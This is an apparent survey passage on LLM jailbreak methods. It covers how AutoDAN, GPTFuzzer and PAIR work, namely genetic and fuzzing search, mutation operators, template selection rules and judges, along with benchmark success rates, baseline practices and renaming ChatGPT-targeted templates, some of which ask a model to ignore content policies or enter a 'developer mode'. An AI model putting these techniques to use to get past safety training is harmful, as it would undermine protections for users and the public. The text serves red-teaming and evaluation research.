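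AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over PAIR nearly disappeared when Tan and colleagues limited each method to ten queries per request. Across three closed models, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 23.3%, PAIR 21.0% and TAP 48.0%. The larger lead was measured on different targets, so the small budget may not fully explain the drop.

*AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) extends AutoDAN-Turbo by trying several prompts or combinations of strategies at each turn. This raised the success rate on o4-mini from 21.2% to as much as 33.7%.

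| | AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | Genetic algorithm | Gradient search, one token at a time | Attacker model with a library of strategies |
| Starts from | Hand-written DAN prompt | Nothing | Practice requests |
| Needs from the target | Token probabilities | Gradients | Text |
| Reported success on a GPT-4 model | 1%, by transfer | 29%, by transfer | 88.5%, directly |

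The scores in the last row come from different requests, judges and versions of GPT-4, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show how badly a reader could misjudge a new attack by looking up the wrong paper. An attack that succeeds on 40% of requests against GPT-4 would look far better than one method called AutoDAN, somewhat better than another, and much worse than AutoDAN-Turbo.

A paper can confuse the two methods even when it cites them separately. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe both 2023 methods correctly in the review of earlier work in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, but in the introduction they list the genetic search with GCG as a "token-level" method and say that such methods often produce gibberish. The genetic search exchanges whole sentences and words, and its main claimed advantage is that the results are readable. Sadasivan and colleagues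 avoid the problem by calling the genetic search AutoDAN-1 and the gradient method AutoDAN-2, and reporting a score for each.

When a paper refers only to "AutoDAN", readers can usually identify the method from the title in its reference list. They can also check the target model, because an AutoDAN score on a closed model that returns only text must come from either transferred prompts or AutoDAN-Turbo.

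## How does GPTFuzzer work, and what does its success rate count?

GPTFuzzer is a black-box attack that starts from jailbreak templates people have shared online. A language model alters the templates, and the program keeps the versions that work. Its success rates are easy to misread because it mainly produces reusable templates rather than prompts for single requests. On Llama 2, its success rate is 58% with the best template, 85% with the best five, and 90% with a separate search for each request.

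### From software testing to prompts

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A typical fuzzer starts with a pool of valid inputs, called seeds. It picks a seed, changes it (by flipping some bits, for example) and runs the program on the result. If the new input causes a crash or reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) reports that one such tool, Google's ClusterFuzz, has found thousands of bugs in Chrome and other software.

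Yu and colleagues applied the same loop to language models in 2023:

1. The program selects a template from the pool.
2. A language model mutates it into a new template.
3. The program inserts a request into the new template and sends the resulting prompt to the target.
4. A judge decides whether the response is a success.
5. If it is, the new template joins the pool. If not, the program discards it.

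The loop repeats until the query budget runs out. The pool starts with 77 human-written templates from an earlier collection. Yu and colleagues left out templates that needed rewriting for each request and condensed each multi-turn template into a single message.

Flipping random characters in a sentence would produce nonsense, so ChatGPT does the mutating, at temperature 1 for variety. It has five operators:

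- Generate writes a new template in a similar style but with different content, such as another fictional scenario.
- Crossover blends two templates into one.
- Expand adds sentences at the beginning.
- Shorten condenses long sentences.
- Rephrase rewords the template but keeps its meaning.

None of these operators changes the request, so the target receives it word for word. Yu and colleagues concede that a defender could therefore block the prompts by searching for keywords. PAIR's attacker, by contrast, can reword the request.

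Using several operators helps. On Llama 2, the best template succeeded on 60% of requests when the search used all five, 47% with crossover alone and 23% with shorten alone. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the GPTFuzzer paper that renames the method, tested removing one operator at a time. The best template's success rate fell by only two to six percentage points, so no single operator seems essential.

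### Choosing which template to mutate

Picking templates at random wastes queries on weak ones, but always picking the most successful one so far may mean missing something better. A standard compromise is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives every template a score and selects the highest:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the average reward that mutations of the template have earned, n is the number of times the program has selected it, N is the total number of iterations, and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours templates that the program has rarely tried.

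With c = 0.5 and N = 100, a template with an average reward of 0.6 after 40 selections scores 0.6 + 0.5 × √(9.21/41), or about 0.84. A template with an average reward of 0.2 after two selections scores 0.2 + 0.5 × √(9.21/3), or about 1.08, so the program tries it next. If its next two rewards are zero, its score falls to about 0.78, and the first template again has the higher score.

Yu and colleagues found that UCB concentrated too heavily on a few families of templates. If one seed succeeds early, the program keeps selecting it and its descendants, so the pool fills with similar texts. They replaced UCB with MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search.

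Tree search arranges the templates in a tree, with the seeds at the top and each successful mutation below its parent. To select a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best UCB-style score until it reaches a template without children. The drawbacks are that the program cannot select a template again once it has children, however good it is, and that it can still go very deep into one branch.

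MCTS-Explore addresses the first drawback by giving the program a chance of stopping at each step on the way down, set at 10% in the 2024 version. For the second, it reduces the reward as the path gets longer:

reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

With the 2024 settings of α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a new template that succeeds on 80% of requests earns 0.6 at the end of a path of length two, but only 0.3 at length five. Any success earns at least 0.2.

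In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared five selection rules on Llama 2 7B, with 100 requests and 50,000 queries.

| Selection rule | Best template | Any of the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34% | 56% |
| Each template in turn | 29% | 57% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50% | 78% |
| UCB | 54% | 82% |
| MCTS-Explore | 58% | 85% |

Favouring successful templates clearly matters, but the choice between UCB and MCTS-Explore matters much less. The two differ by three or four points, which is about one standard deviation across repeated runs of MCTS-Explore.

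### The judge

A software fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but GPTFuzzer needs a judge to classify responses as harmful or not. Human judges would be too slow, and GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half to label 1,540 responses. Yu and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa, a small language model that can run locally, and it labelled the same responses in 37 seconds.

To train RoBERTa to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded, the researchers sent ChatGPT every combination of the 77 templates and 100 requests and labelled the 7,700 responses by hand. They counted a response as a success if it supplied the harmful content, even with a warning, but not if it adopted the requested persona and withheld the content. They trained RoBERTa on 80% of the responses and tested it on the rest, which came from different requests. It agreed with the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and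 71% for keyword matching.

The 96% may overstate the judge's accuracy in actual use. The test responses were all ChatGPT's replies to the same 77 templates used for the training responses, but in the experiments the judge also assessed other models' responses to new templates.

### Direct attacks

Yu and colleagues first tried the 77 seeds unchanged on 100 requests about crime, discrimination and other prohibited subjects. The best seed succeeded on 99% of requests against both ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B, which left GPTFuzzer almost nothing to improve. Against Llama 2 7B, the best seed succeeded on 20%, and all 77 seeds failed on 46 of the requests. Most of the 2023 experiments therefore used Llama 2.

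The GPTFuzzer paper tested the method in two ways. In the single-request attack, GPTFuzzer searched for a separate template for each of the 46 resistant requests, with up to 500 queries per request. In the multi-request attack, it tested every new template on all 100 requests, with 50,000 queries in total, enough for about 500 templates. The paper repeated both attacks with different sets of seeds.

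| Seeds | Single-request: successes out of 46 | Single-request: average queries | Multi-request: best template | Multi-request: any of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

GPTFuzzer clearly improved on its seeds, whose best five together had reached 47%. The multi-request scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best templates using the same 100 requests they reported results on. Some of the variation between the sets of seeds is probably chance, since it would be strange if seeds that had never worked really produced a better top template than seeds that had.

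False positives are a particular concern in the single-request attack, which stops at the first response the judge accepts. In the validation test, the judge wrongly accepted 2.7% of the responses that people had labelled as refusals. At that rate, a search of 500 queries would almost always end in a false success. The rate was evidently lower on Llama 2, where the search with the weakest seeds failed on 25 requests after 500 queries each, so the judge rejected all 12,500 responses. Llama 2's refusals were probably easier to recognise than ChatGPT's.

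For the 2024 version, Yu and colleagues selected 100 harder requests, on which all 77 seeds had failed against both Llama 2 7B and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. With up to 500 queries per request, GPTFuzzer succeeded on about 97 of them against GPT-3.5 and 90 against Llama 2, averaged over five runs. It used an average of 225 queries against GPT-3.5 and 345 against Llama 2, at a cost of five or six cents per request.

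### Transfer to Bard, Claude 2 and PaLM 2

GPTFuzzer's best-known results come from a transfer attack in the 2023 paper. Yu and colleagues ran the search on ChatGPT, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together, with 100 requests and 80,000 queries. They kept a template only if it had some success on all three models, then tested the five best templates on 100 new requests. Using new requests avoids the selection problem in the direct attacks.

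The GPTFuzzer paper reports success rates of 61% on Google's Bard, 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2 and 95% on Google's PaLM 2. The hand-written templates came second on these commercial models, ahead of GCG.

These figures count a request as a success if any of the five templates worked, a detail missing from the paper's introduction, where the figures appear. A single template may do much worse. If the templates succeeded independently, each would need a success rate of only 17% for the five to reach 61% together, or 37% to reach 90%. Some requests are harder than others for every template, so the individual rates were probably higher, but they could still be far below the combined figures.

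The 2024 version repeated the experiment with new templates and requests. The best single template had a success rate above 40% on eight of twelve other models. The best five together exceeded 80% on seven models, including PaLM 2 but not Claude 2. Their success rate was lowest on Gemini 1.0. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Templates and requests

The 2024 paper gives each way of counting its own name, which makes the differences easier to see. Its results for Llama 2 7B were:

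| Name in the 2024 paper | A request counts as a success if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ASR | the best single template works on it | 58% |
| Ensemble ASR | at least one of the five best templates works on it | 85% |
| Jailbreaking question number | a search for that request finds a working template within 500 queries | 90% |

PAIR's success rate is closest to the last of these, though PAIR's default budget is 90 queries per request instead of 500. The "highest ASR" measures how many requests a single fixed template works on, which PAIR is not designed to optimise. Comparing it with PAIR's score would disadvantage GPTFuzzer, because the template is tried only once on each request and is not adapted. Other papers sometimes use different names for these measures. Gohil, for example, reports an "attack success rate" and notes that it is the same measure as the jailbreaking question number.

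The gap between the measures depends on how often the templates succeed on the same requests. Two templates that each work on half the requests could together cover anything from 50% to 100% of them. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Amazon's extension of GPTFuzzer, found that GPTFuzzer's templates often succeeded on the same requests and failed on the harder ones. On 100 new requests to GPT-4o, TurboFuzzLLM's best template succeeded on 69%, its best five together on 92%, and its whole collection on 97%.

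Reusing a template can also save queries overall, but only over many requests. PAIR averages roughly 58 queries per request on GPT-4, so a template search that took 50,000 queries would come out ahead only after nearly 900 requests, assuming the template worked as often as PAIR did. GPTFuzzer therefore suits someone who wants to produce many attack prompts, as Goel and colleagues did, better than someone with a few requests to test.

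In the multi-request attack, GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every request, even if the template keeps failing, so it performs badly when queries are limited. Goel and colleagues gave it 4,000 queries for 200 requests, enough to test only 20 templates in full, and it succeeded on 28% of requests against GPT-4o. Their own method succeeded on 98% with the same number of queries, but on only 31% without its rule for abandoning a template after a run of failures. GPTFuzzer's low score in this test seems to be due at least as much to how it allocated its queries as to the quality of its templates.

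"Template" can also mean a chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses MCTS-Explore to search for altered chat templates, whereas GPTFuzzer changes only the text of the user's message.

### Does GPTFuzzer depend on public templates?

Like AutoDAN's starting prompt, GPTFuzzer's seeds are public, so developers can train their models to refuse them. Yu and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-3.5. An average of 52 of the 77 seeds worked on any given request to the March 2023 version, but only 22 worked on the June version. The success rates of seven seeds fell by more than 90 percentage points. The best seed still succeeded on 99% of requests, so the update would barely have hindered a determined attacker.

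Gohil argues that developers have probably trained newer models against these templates. The evidence is one hand-written template that worked on an older GPT-3.5 model but not on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some seeds also mention OpenAI by name, which is a problem when a researcher uses them on another company's model.

Yu and colleagues reply that weak seeds are enough. In the multi-request attack on Llama 2, the 47 seeds that had never worked produced templates about as good as those from the full set. On ChatGPT, three such seeds led to a template that succeeded on all 100 requests. They suggest that a failed seed can still contain a useful technique, which mutation makes effective again.

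This is good evidence that a seed does not need to work in its original form. However, in the single-request attack, where queries were limited, weak seeds succeeded on fewer than half of the requests and used about 16 times as many queries as the five best seeds. The 2024 experiment does not settle whether seeds need to work in their original form, because it selected requests on which every seed had failed, and many of those seeds may still have worked on other requests.

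It is also unclear whether the reply holds for current models. A developer who trains a model on many variations of the public templates may block the underlying techniques as well as the original wording. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates tend to share expressions and structures with their seeds, and that the method has difficulty producing new kinds of attack.

Gohil replaced the old seeds with new ones written by a language model on the same broad themes, and reports an average success rate of 99% across nine models from 2023 to early 2025. The new seeds may explain much of that rate, but Gohil also replaced GPTFuzzer's mutation method and judge. Running the original GPTFuzzer on a current model with the 77 old seeds, then again with new ones, would show how much of a low score is due to the age of the seeds.

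## How are the three methods used as baselines, and how do they score today?

Papers from 2026 still use PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer as baselines, about three years after the methods appeared. Their success rates on recent models are often in single digits, so a new attack can beat them without being strong. Their scores also vary widely between papers. PAIR's published success rate on Llama 2 ranges from 0% to 56%, depending on who ran it and how.

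### Where baseline scores come from

A researcher can get a baseline score by copying it from an earlier paper, looking it up in a shared benchmark, or rerunning the method.

Copying published scores takes the least work, but it hides the conditions of the original test and sometimes even which test was used. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a new attack, PiF, with six others on GPT-4, using scores from the original papers. It lists a 26.4% success rate for AutoDAN, but AutoDAN's own paper reports about 1% on GPT-4. The higher figure may come from another paper that used AutoDAN as a baseline with its own settings. Lin, Li and colleagues also list 60% for LLM-Fuzzer, the later version of GPTFuzzer, without saying which of LLM-Fuzzer's three measures this is.

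A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems because it tests every method on the same requests and targets, with the same judge. But its scores go out of date as developers release new models, and its maintainers have to choose settings for every method. Someone who looks up a score may not know that the benchmark ran a method with a weaker helper model than the original paper used.

Rerunning a baseline on the new attack's own targets gives the most relevant score, but it requires many small decisions that a results table doesn't show. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, is unusually open about them. Its PAIR runs used Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023, as the attacker. No response reached the score of 10 that PAIR's original code requires, which would have made PAIR's success rate zero, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 9. For AutoDAN-GA and LLM-Fuzzer, they used GPT-4o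 to rewrite prompts and applied a different test of success, so the three methods' scores were not produced under the same conditions.

### What the benchmarks standardise

Four benchmarks are relevant to these methods. The oldest are HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the evaluation of 17 attacks whose plain-request scores appeared in the first section. The newest benchmark is from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its first full results.

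| Benchmark | Requests | Target models | Judge | Which of the three it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510, of which 400 are text only | 21 downloadable and eight closed, for text attacks | Trained classifier | PAIR and AutoDAN |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Four | Language model, safe or unsafe | PAIR |
| JailbreakRadar | 160 | Nine | GPT-4 Turbo | All three |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 | Eight, all downloadable | Several language models, checked against human labels | Secret |

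JailbreakRadar can be used to rank all three methods, unlike HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which don't include GPTFuzzer. For each request, it lets an attack change its prompt up to 50 times and takes one response to each prompt. The averages below group its results by the kind of access the researchers had to the target model. The last column shows how much attack success remained after they switched on eight defences together.

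| | Five models run locally | Four models run through a service | All models, with eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 70% | n/a | 0% |
| PAIR | 53% | 78% | 16% |
| GPTFuzzer | 53% | 63% | 0% |
| Plain request | 40% | 45% | n/a |

Chu and colleagues report overall averages of 70% for AutoDAN, 64% for PAIR and 58% for GPTFuzzer, but AutoDAN's average covers only the five local models. On those five, AutoDAN leads and the other two are level. On the remaining four, where AutoDAN could not run, PAIR is ahead of GPTFuzzer.

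The plain request does so well partly because many of the questions are not clearly harmful. On Llama 3.1, PAIR scored 41%, the plain request 39% and GPTFuzzer 25%, so wrapping a question in a GPTFuzzer template made an answer less likely. Chu and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question inside it.

Their defence results support this explanation. Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier that looks for jailbreak prompts, cut AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 0% and GPTFuzzer's from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 64% to 56%. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer start from public prompts, and their output still resembles those prompts closely enough for a classifier to detect, whereas PAIR writes its prompts from scratch. Chu and colleagues recommend that researchers give lower priority to attacks that modify known jailbreaks.

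The MLCommons benchmark compares models rather than attacks. It sends each of its 264 requests to the target unmodified and then inside various jailbreaks, and measures how much less safe the responses become. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective category, with 35.7% of responses unsafe. AutoDAN's and GPTFuzzer's prompts seem to belong in this category, but MLCommons keeps the list of attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them. Outsiders therefore cannot take a baseline score from it. If PAIR is on the list, it runs only as a transfer attack, since the benchmark sends finished prompts and does not adapt them to the target's responses.

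Maple and colleagues also could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks. They point to differing definitions of success, newer target models, and prompts that transfer poorly from the model they were made for. All three can affect a baseline score copied from an earlier paper.

### The baselines in recent attack papers

Four attack papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the details vary. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) introduces JailExpert, which stores earlier successful attacks and reuses the most suitable ones. *FORGEDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends AutoDAN with more kinds of mutation and a different fitness score. *CRaFT* changes the target's internal activations instead of its prompt. The fourth paper introduces PiF, which replaces words in the request with near-synonyms.

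| Paper | Baseline | Budget | Attacker or helper model | Target | Baseline score | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | PAIR without its judge | 50 iterations | Llama 2 7B as source model | Llama 2 13B | 56% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | PAIR | Not in main text | Not in main text | Average of seven models | 38% | 90% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPTFuzzer with 77 seeds | Not in main text | Not in main text | Average of seven models | 66% | 90% |
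| Cheng and colleagues | AutoDAN-HGA | Not in set-up section | Not in set-up section | Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 98% |
| Cheng and colleagues | PAIR | Not in set-up section | Not in set-up section | Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 98% |
| *CRaFT* | AutoDAN, HarmBench code | Population of 16 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 1B | 4% | 57% |

The new attack beats the baselines in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, but some of the baselines look suspiciously weak. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, hand-written DAN prompts succeeded on 24% of requests to Gemma 2 9B, about twice AutoDAN's rate. On Qwen2.5 7B, the DAN prompts scored 41% and AutoDAN 27%. AutoDAN starts from a DAN prompt and tries to improve it, so a proper search should rarely do worse than that prompt. The search may have been too short, started from a weaker prompt, or run on a different model. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3 through an online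 service, and they don't make clear how AutoDAN obtained the token probabilities it needs.

AutoDAN's score in *CRaFT* is even weaker, averaging 3.8% across four test sets, compared with 6.7% for the plain request. The researchers think the target recognised a familiar jailbreak pattern and refused more firmly. CRaFT's 57% is far higher than both, but beating AutoDAN is no further evidence of its strength, because the plain request was already the harder baseline to beat. The comparison also mixes two kinds of access, because CRaFT must edit the model while the model is running.

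The JailExpert comparison has a different problem. JailExpert starts with a store of past attacks that includes GPTFuzzer's successes against the same target models on another set of requests, while GPTFuzzer has to search from scratch. Reusing earlier successes may be a sensible way to build an attack, but it makes JailExpert's lead weak evidence that its search method is better.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of the test proposed at the end of the previous section. They ran GPTFuzzer on Llama 2 7B with its 77 original seeds and with 48 templates taken from its own successful attacks. It succeeded more often and needed fewer queries with the new templates. The old seeds evidently make GPTFuzzer less effective, but the test doesn't show that their age is the cause, because the new templates had already been optimised once.

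### Scores on recent models

PAIR now does poorly on many closed models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a paper from November that introduces a new attack, reports a success rate of 2% for PAIR on GPT-4o, compared with 84% for the new attack. PAIR reached 42% on Qwen2.5 7B, a small downloadable model.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports PAIR results for two much newer models. PAIR produced 333 confirmed jailbreaks in 4,346 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (7.7%) and 177 in 3,766 on Claude Fable 5 (4.7%). A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judges agreed. These percentages are shares of attempts, so they are not comparable with PAIR's usual score, which is the share of requests with at least one success. That share could be considerably higher if PAIR makes several attempts on each request. The study calls the Fable 5 figure a lower bound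 because the run covered only 27 of 55 subcategories. Covering the rest could only have added to the number of jailbreaks, but it could have raised or lowered the rate.

GPTFuzzer's results depend even more on the target. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it succeeded 79% of the time on Llama 3, 34% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. AutoDAN has fewer recent figures because it cannot search on most closed models. Its best recent results on such models are the transfer scores of around 15% on o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash described earlier.

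Some evidence suggests that PAIR is not yet obsolete. *LJ-Bench* (2026) tested ten attacks on Gemini and GPT models with questions about crimes under US law. PAIR was the most effective, and the attacks ranked in the same order under all four judges. However, a method that rewrites the request with one of five persuasive techniques did nearly as well on the Gemini models. Iteration seems to matter more on Claude. In the red-team study, a single persuasive prompt without feedback succeeded in 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5, well below PAIR's rates.

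On some targets, beating these baselines still shows that a new attack is not among the weakest. PAIR scored 42% on Qwen2.5 7B, where three other published attacks scored 14% or less. On GPT-4o, PAIR scored 2% and the same three attacks scored zero. A new attack could beat PAIR there with a success rate of 5%, so a win alone would not show whether it was slightly better or very good.

Much stronger baselines are available. Simple Adaptive Attacks, a 2024 method that combines a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix, averaged 87% in JailbreakRadar. *For Research Purpose Only* lists its strongest version at 100% on GPT-4o, a figure apparently taken from earlier work, compared with 84% for the paper's own attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks from their papers and ran them on ten models under the same rules. Thirteen succeeded at least 70% of the time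 on six or more models. An attack that beats PAIR on a model where PAIR scores 2% could still be weaker than a dozen earlier methods.

### How far published scores diverge

Llama 2 has been a target for long enough to show how much the scores for one method can vary.

| Source | Version of Llama 2 | PAIR | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods' own papers | 7B | 10% in 2023, 4% in 2024 | 58%, 85% or 90%, depending on the measure |
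| Mehrotra and colleagues | 7B | 0% | n/a |
| Chu and colleagues | 7B | 48% | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | 36% | 54% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Not specified | n/a | 39% |
| Lin and colleagues | 13B | 56% | n/a |

Even the order of PAIR and GPTFuzzer changes between papers, with PAIR seven points ahead in JailbreakRadar and 18 points behind in the JailExpert paper. The gap between papers can be just as large on other models. On Llama 3, GPTFuzzer scored 79% in *CASCADE*, 62% in the JailExpert paper and 31% in JailbreakRadar, where it did worse than the plain request.

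One large gap is between the 4% in PAIR's own paper and the 56% that Lin and colleagues report. Most of the differences between the two tests are known:

- PAIR's own test used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, while Lin and colleagues used the 520 from AdvBench.
- The first target was Llama 2 7B, and the second was the larger 13B model.
- The original search ran directly on the target for up to 90 queries. Lin and colleagues generated the prompts on Llama 2 7B, with at most 50 iterations, and transferred them.
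- The original judge was Llama Guard. Lin and colleagues used keyword matching, and they removed the judge that normally guides PAIR's search.

One possible difference is unknown. PAIR's paper used Meta's default system prompt, but Lin and colleagues do not state what system prompt they used.

The judge is the most likely cause. Transfer should make the attack harder, and in PAIR's own tests, prompts that had worked on GPT-4 rarely worked on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate how harmful the responses were, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and PAIR averaged only 1.52. Even if every response that failed the keyword test scored the minimum of 1, the "successes" would average about 1.9, and a score of 2 means a warning or some general information. So most of the 56% seem to be responses that avoided the listed refusal phrases without giving much help.

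A second gap, between GPTFuzzer's 90% on Claude 2 and PAIR's 0% on Claude 2.1, comes from two tests that had little in common. GPTFuzzer's test counted a request as a success if any of five transferred templates worked, according to a small RoBERTa judge. PAIR attacked its target directly, with different requests and Llama Guard as the judge. The targets were also different versions of Claude, and Anthropic may have strengthened the later one against known jailbreaks.

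The separate effects of these differences are unknown, but the results for hand-written templates offer one clue. These templates were the second-best method on the commercial models in GPTFuzzer's test, but ten of them averaged 0% on Claude 2.1 in PAIR's test. Since attacks similar to GPTFuzzer's also failed completely under PAIR's conditions, the target, requests and judge probably explain more of the gap than the search methods do. GPTFuzzer's own score was also unstable. Its best five templates did not exceed 80% on Claude 2 when its creators repeated the experiment in 2024.

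### Should researchers keep the old baselines?

The main argument for keeping the three methods as baselines is continuity. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, from August 2026, still uses PAIR and AutoDAN on the small set of AdvBench requests that PAIR's paper introduced. Readers know these methods, and their code is public, so anyone can run them on a new model. A secret set of attacks like MLCommons's is harder to train against, but outside researchers cannot use it to check a claim about a new method.

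Reusing the same baselines over the years has limited value because papers run them with many different settings. A PAIR score from 2026 can be compared with one from 2023 only if the attacker model, requests, judge and budget are the same, and they rarely are. Even researchers who use the same public code may run it differently.

The arguments against the old baselines are their age, public prompts and weak default settings. Software such as Prompt Guard can easily detect prompts descended from DAN and GPTFuzzer's seeds. Weak settings can make a method look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues first ran GCG without its ensemble technique, which tries several suffixes and counts a success if any of them works. GCG scored 1.4% on Llama 2 13B. With the settings its creators recommend, its score on Llama 2 rose to 32.1%.

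PAIR is the best of the three to keep using as a baseline. It doesn't need a public jailbreak to start from, it works on closed models, and researchers can replace its old attacker model with a current one. The original versions of AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer are now mainly useful for comparison with earlier work. When either scores lower than the same request with no jailbreak, beating it doesn't show that a new attack works.

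## What goes wrong when a prompt is moved to another provider's model by swapping names?

Many public jailbreak templates address ChatGPT by name and mention OpenAI. To try them on Claude or Gemini, researchers often replace the two names and leave the rest unchanged. This practice, name substitution, fixes only the most visible mismatch between a prompt and its new target. A renamed template may score badly because nobody adapted it properly, and a new attack that searches for prompts directly on the target will then look stronger than it is. How much the names themselves matter is largely unknown.

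### Why researchers swap names

ChatGPT users wrote most of the early jailbreaks, so the public collections often name it. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) gathered 78 templates, some of which include instructions to ignore OpenAI's content policies. In November 2023, the second most popular template on the website Jailbreak Chat had the model imitate ChatGPT in a "developer mode", according to *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024). Most of the templates still in use that are listed in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (June 2026) name ChatGPT, though one refers only to "a Chatbot".

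*When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) took its AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer baselines from the released code, and prints AutoDAN's default starting prompt with ChatGPT's name still in it. In *MasterKey*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 85 public prompts on four chatbots, changing "ChatGPT" and "GPT" to the names of Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat where necessary. They called this keyword substitution and saw it as a way to make the comparison fair. When training a model to write new prompts, they removed the names altogether, so that "OpenAI" became "developer" and "ChatGPT" became "you".

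A well-documented later case comes from research on copyright. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, tested whether jailbreaks could get models to reproduce protected books and song lyrics. They started from the same 78 templates, dropped two that needed several turns of conversation, and replaced "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" in the other 76 with the target's name and its developer's. They also ran PAIR directly on two of the models. The refusal rates for 50 copyrighted bestsellers were:

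| Target | Plain request | 76 templates, average | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 97.4% | 22.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0% | 81.4% | 20.0% |

It is doubtful that renaming ruined the templates in the Claude row, because the GPT-3.5 row shows that model, which needed no new names, still refusing the templates far more often than the plain request. Liu, Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned to recognise the templates, or that templates written for other purposes do not suit copyright.

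The two methods also had different chances to succeed, because PAIR could revise its prompt for each book, while the templates' figure is an average over all 76. A refusal rate of 97.4% means about two of the 76 templates avoided a refusal on each book, on average, so counting only the best template for each book might have given the templates a much better result.

AutoDAN's released code seems to insert the names of the target model and its developer automatically, though the evidence is indirect. Conference slides by AutoDAN's creators, Liu and colleagues, show prompts that address Guanaco or Llama 2 but otherwise closely follow the ChatGPT version. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) includes an AutoDAN prompt that names both the target, Vicuna, and its developer, LMSYS. AutoDAN's word-level search skips proper nouns, so it is unlikely to correct a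 wrong name.

### What the swap does not fix

Swapping the names in a prompt leaves its other claims about the old product in place. One prompt in the AutoDAN slides describes a Guanaco "developer mode" launched in mid-2022, although Guanaco dates from 2023. The Vicuna prompt includes a claim that LMSYS had withdrawn such a mode. These examples don't show that the false claims make a prompt less effective. The mid-2022 date was also wrong for ChatGPT, which launched that November, yet templates that simulate a jailbroken model had a 93.5% success rate on ChatGPT in 2023, among the highest of any kind of template.

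References to company policy have a similar problem. After the swap, a template that mentioned OpenAI's content policies mentions Anthropic's or Google's, which may cover different things. Deng and colleagues compared four providers, found that only four of ten categories of request were off limits at all of them, and restricted their tests to those four categories. A researcher who skips this comparison may count an answer as a jailbreak even though the new provider allows it.

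Automatic replacement can also damage the text. The five templates printed in *SHIELD* spell OpenAI's name in three ways and ChatGPT's in several, so a case-sensitive replacement would miss some spellings and leave a prompt that addresses Claude in one sentence and ChatGPT in the next. A program that replaces "GPT" before "ChatGPT" would produce "ChatBard". If the program inserts the request before replacing the names, it can also change the request. A request to imitate an OpenAI press release would become one about Anthropic, and the two arms of the experiment would no longer use the same request. These errors are inferred from how the method works, and neither *MasterKey* nor *SHIELD* reports any, but a researcher can check for them by comparing the texts before and after replacement.

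The evidence is much better that a prompt found by search suits the model it was found on. Swapping names doesn't repeat that search on the new model. AutoDAN's prompts from Vicuna rarely worked on Llama 2. The loss depends on the pair of models. Between Vicuna and Guanaco, which both descend from Meta's first Llama model, Liu and colleagues recorded transfer rates of 71% in one direction and 74% in the other.

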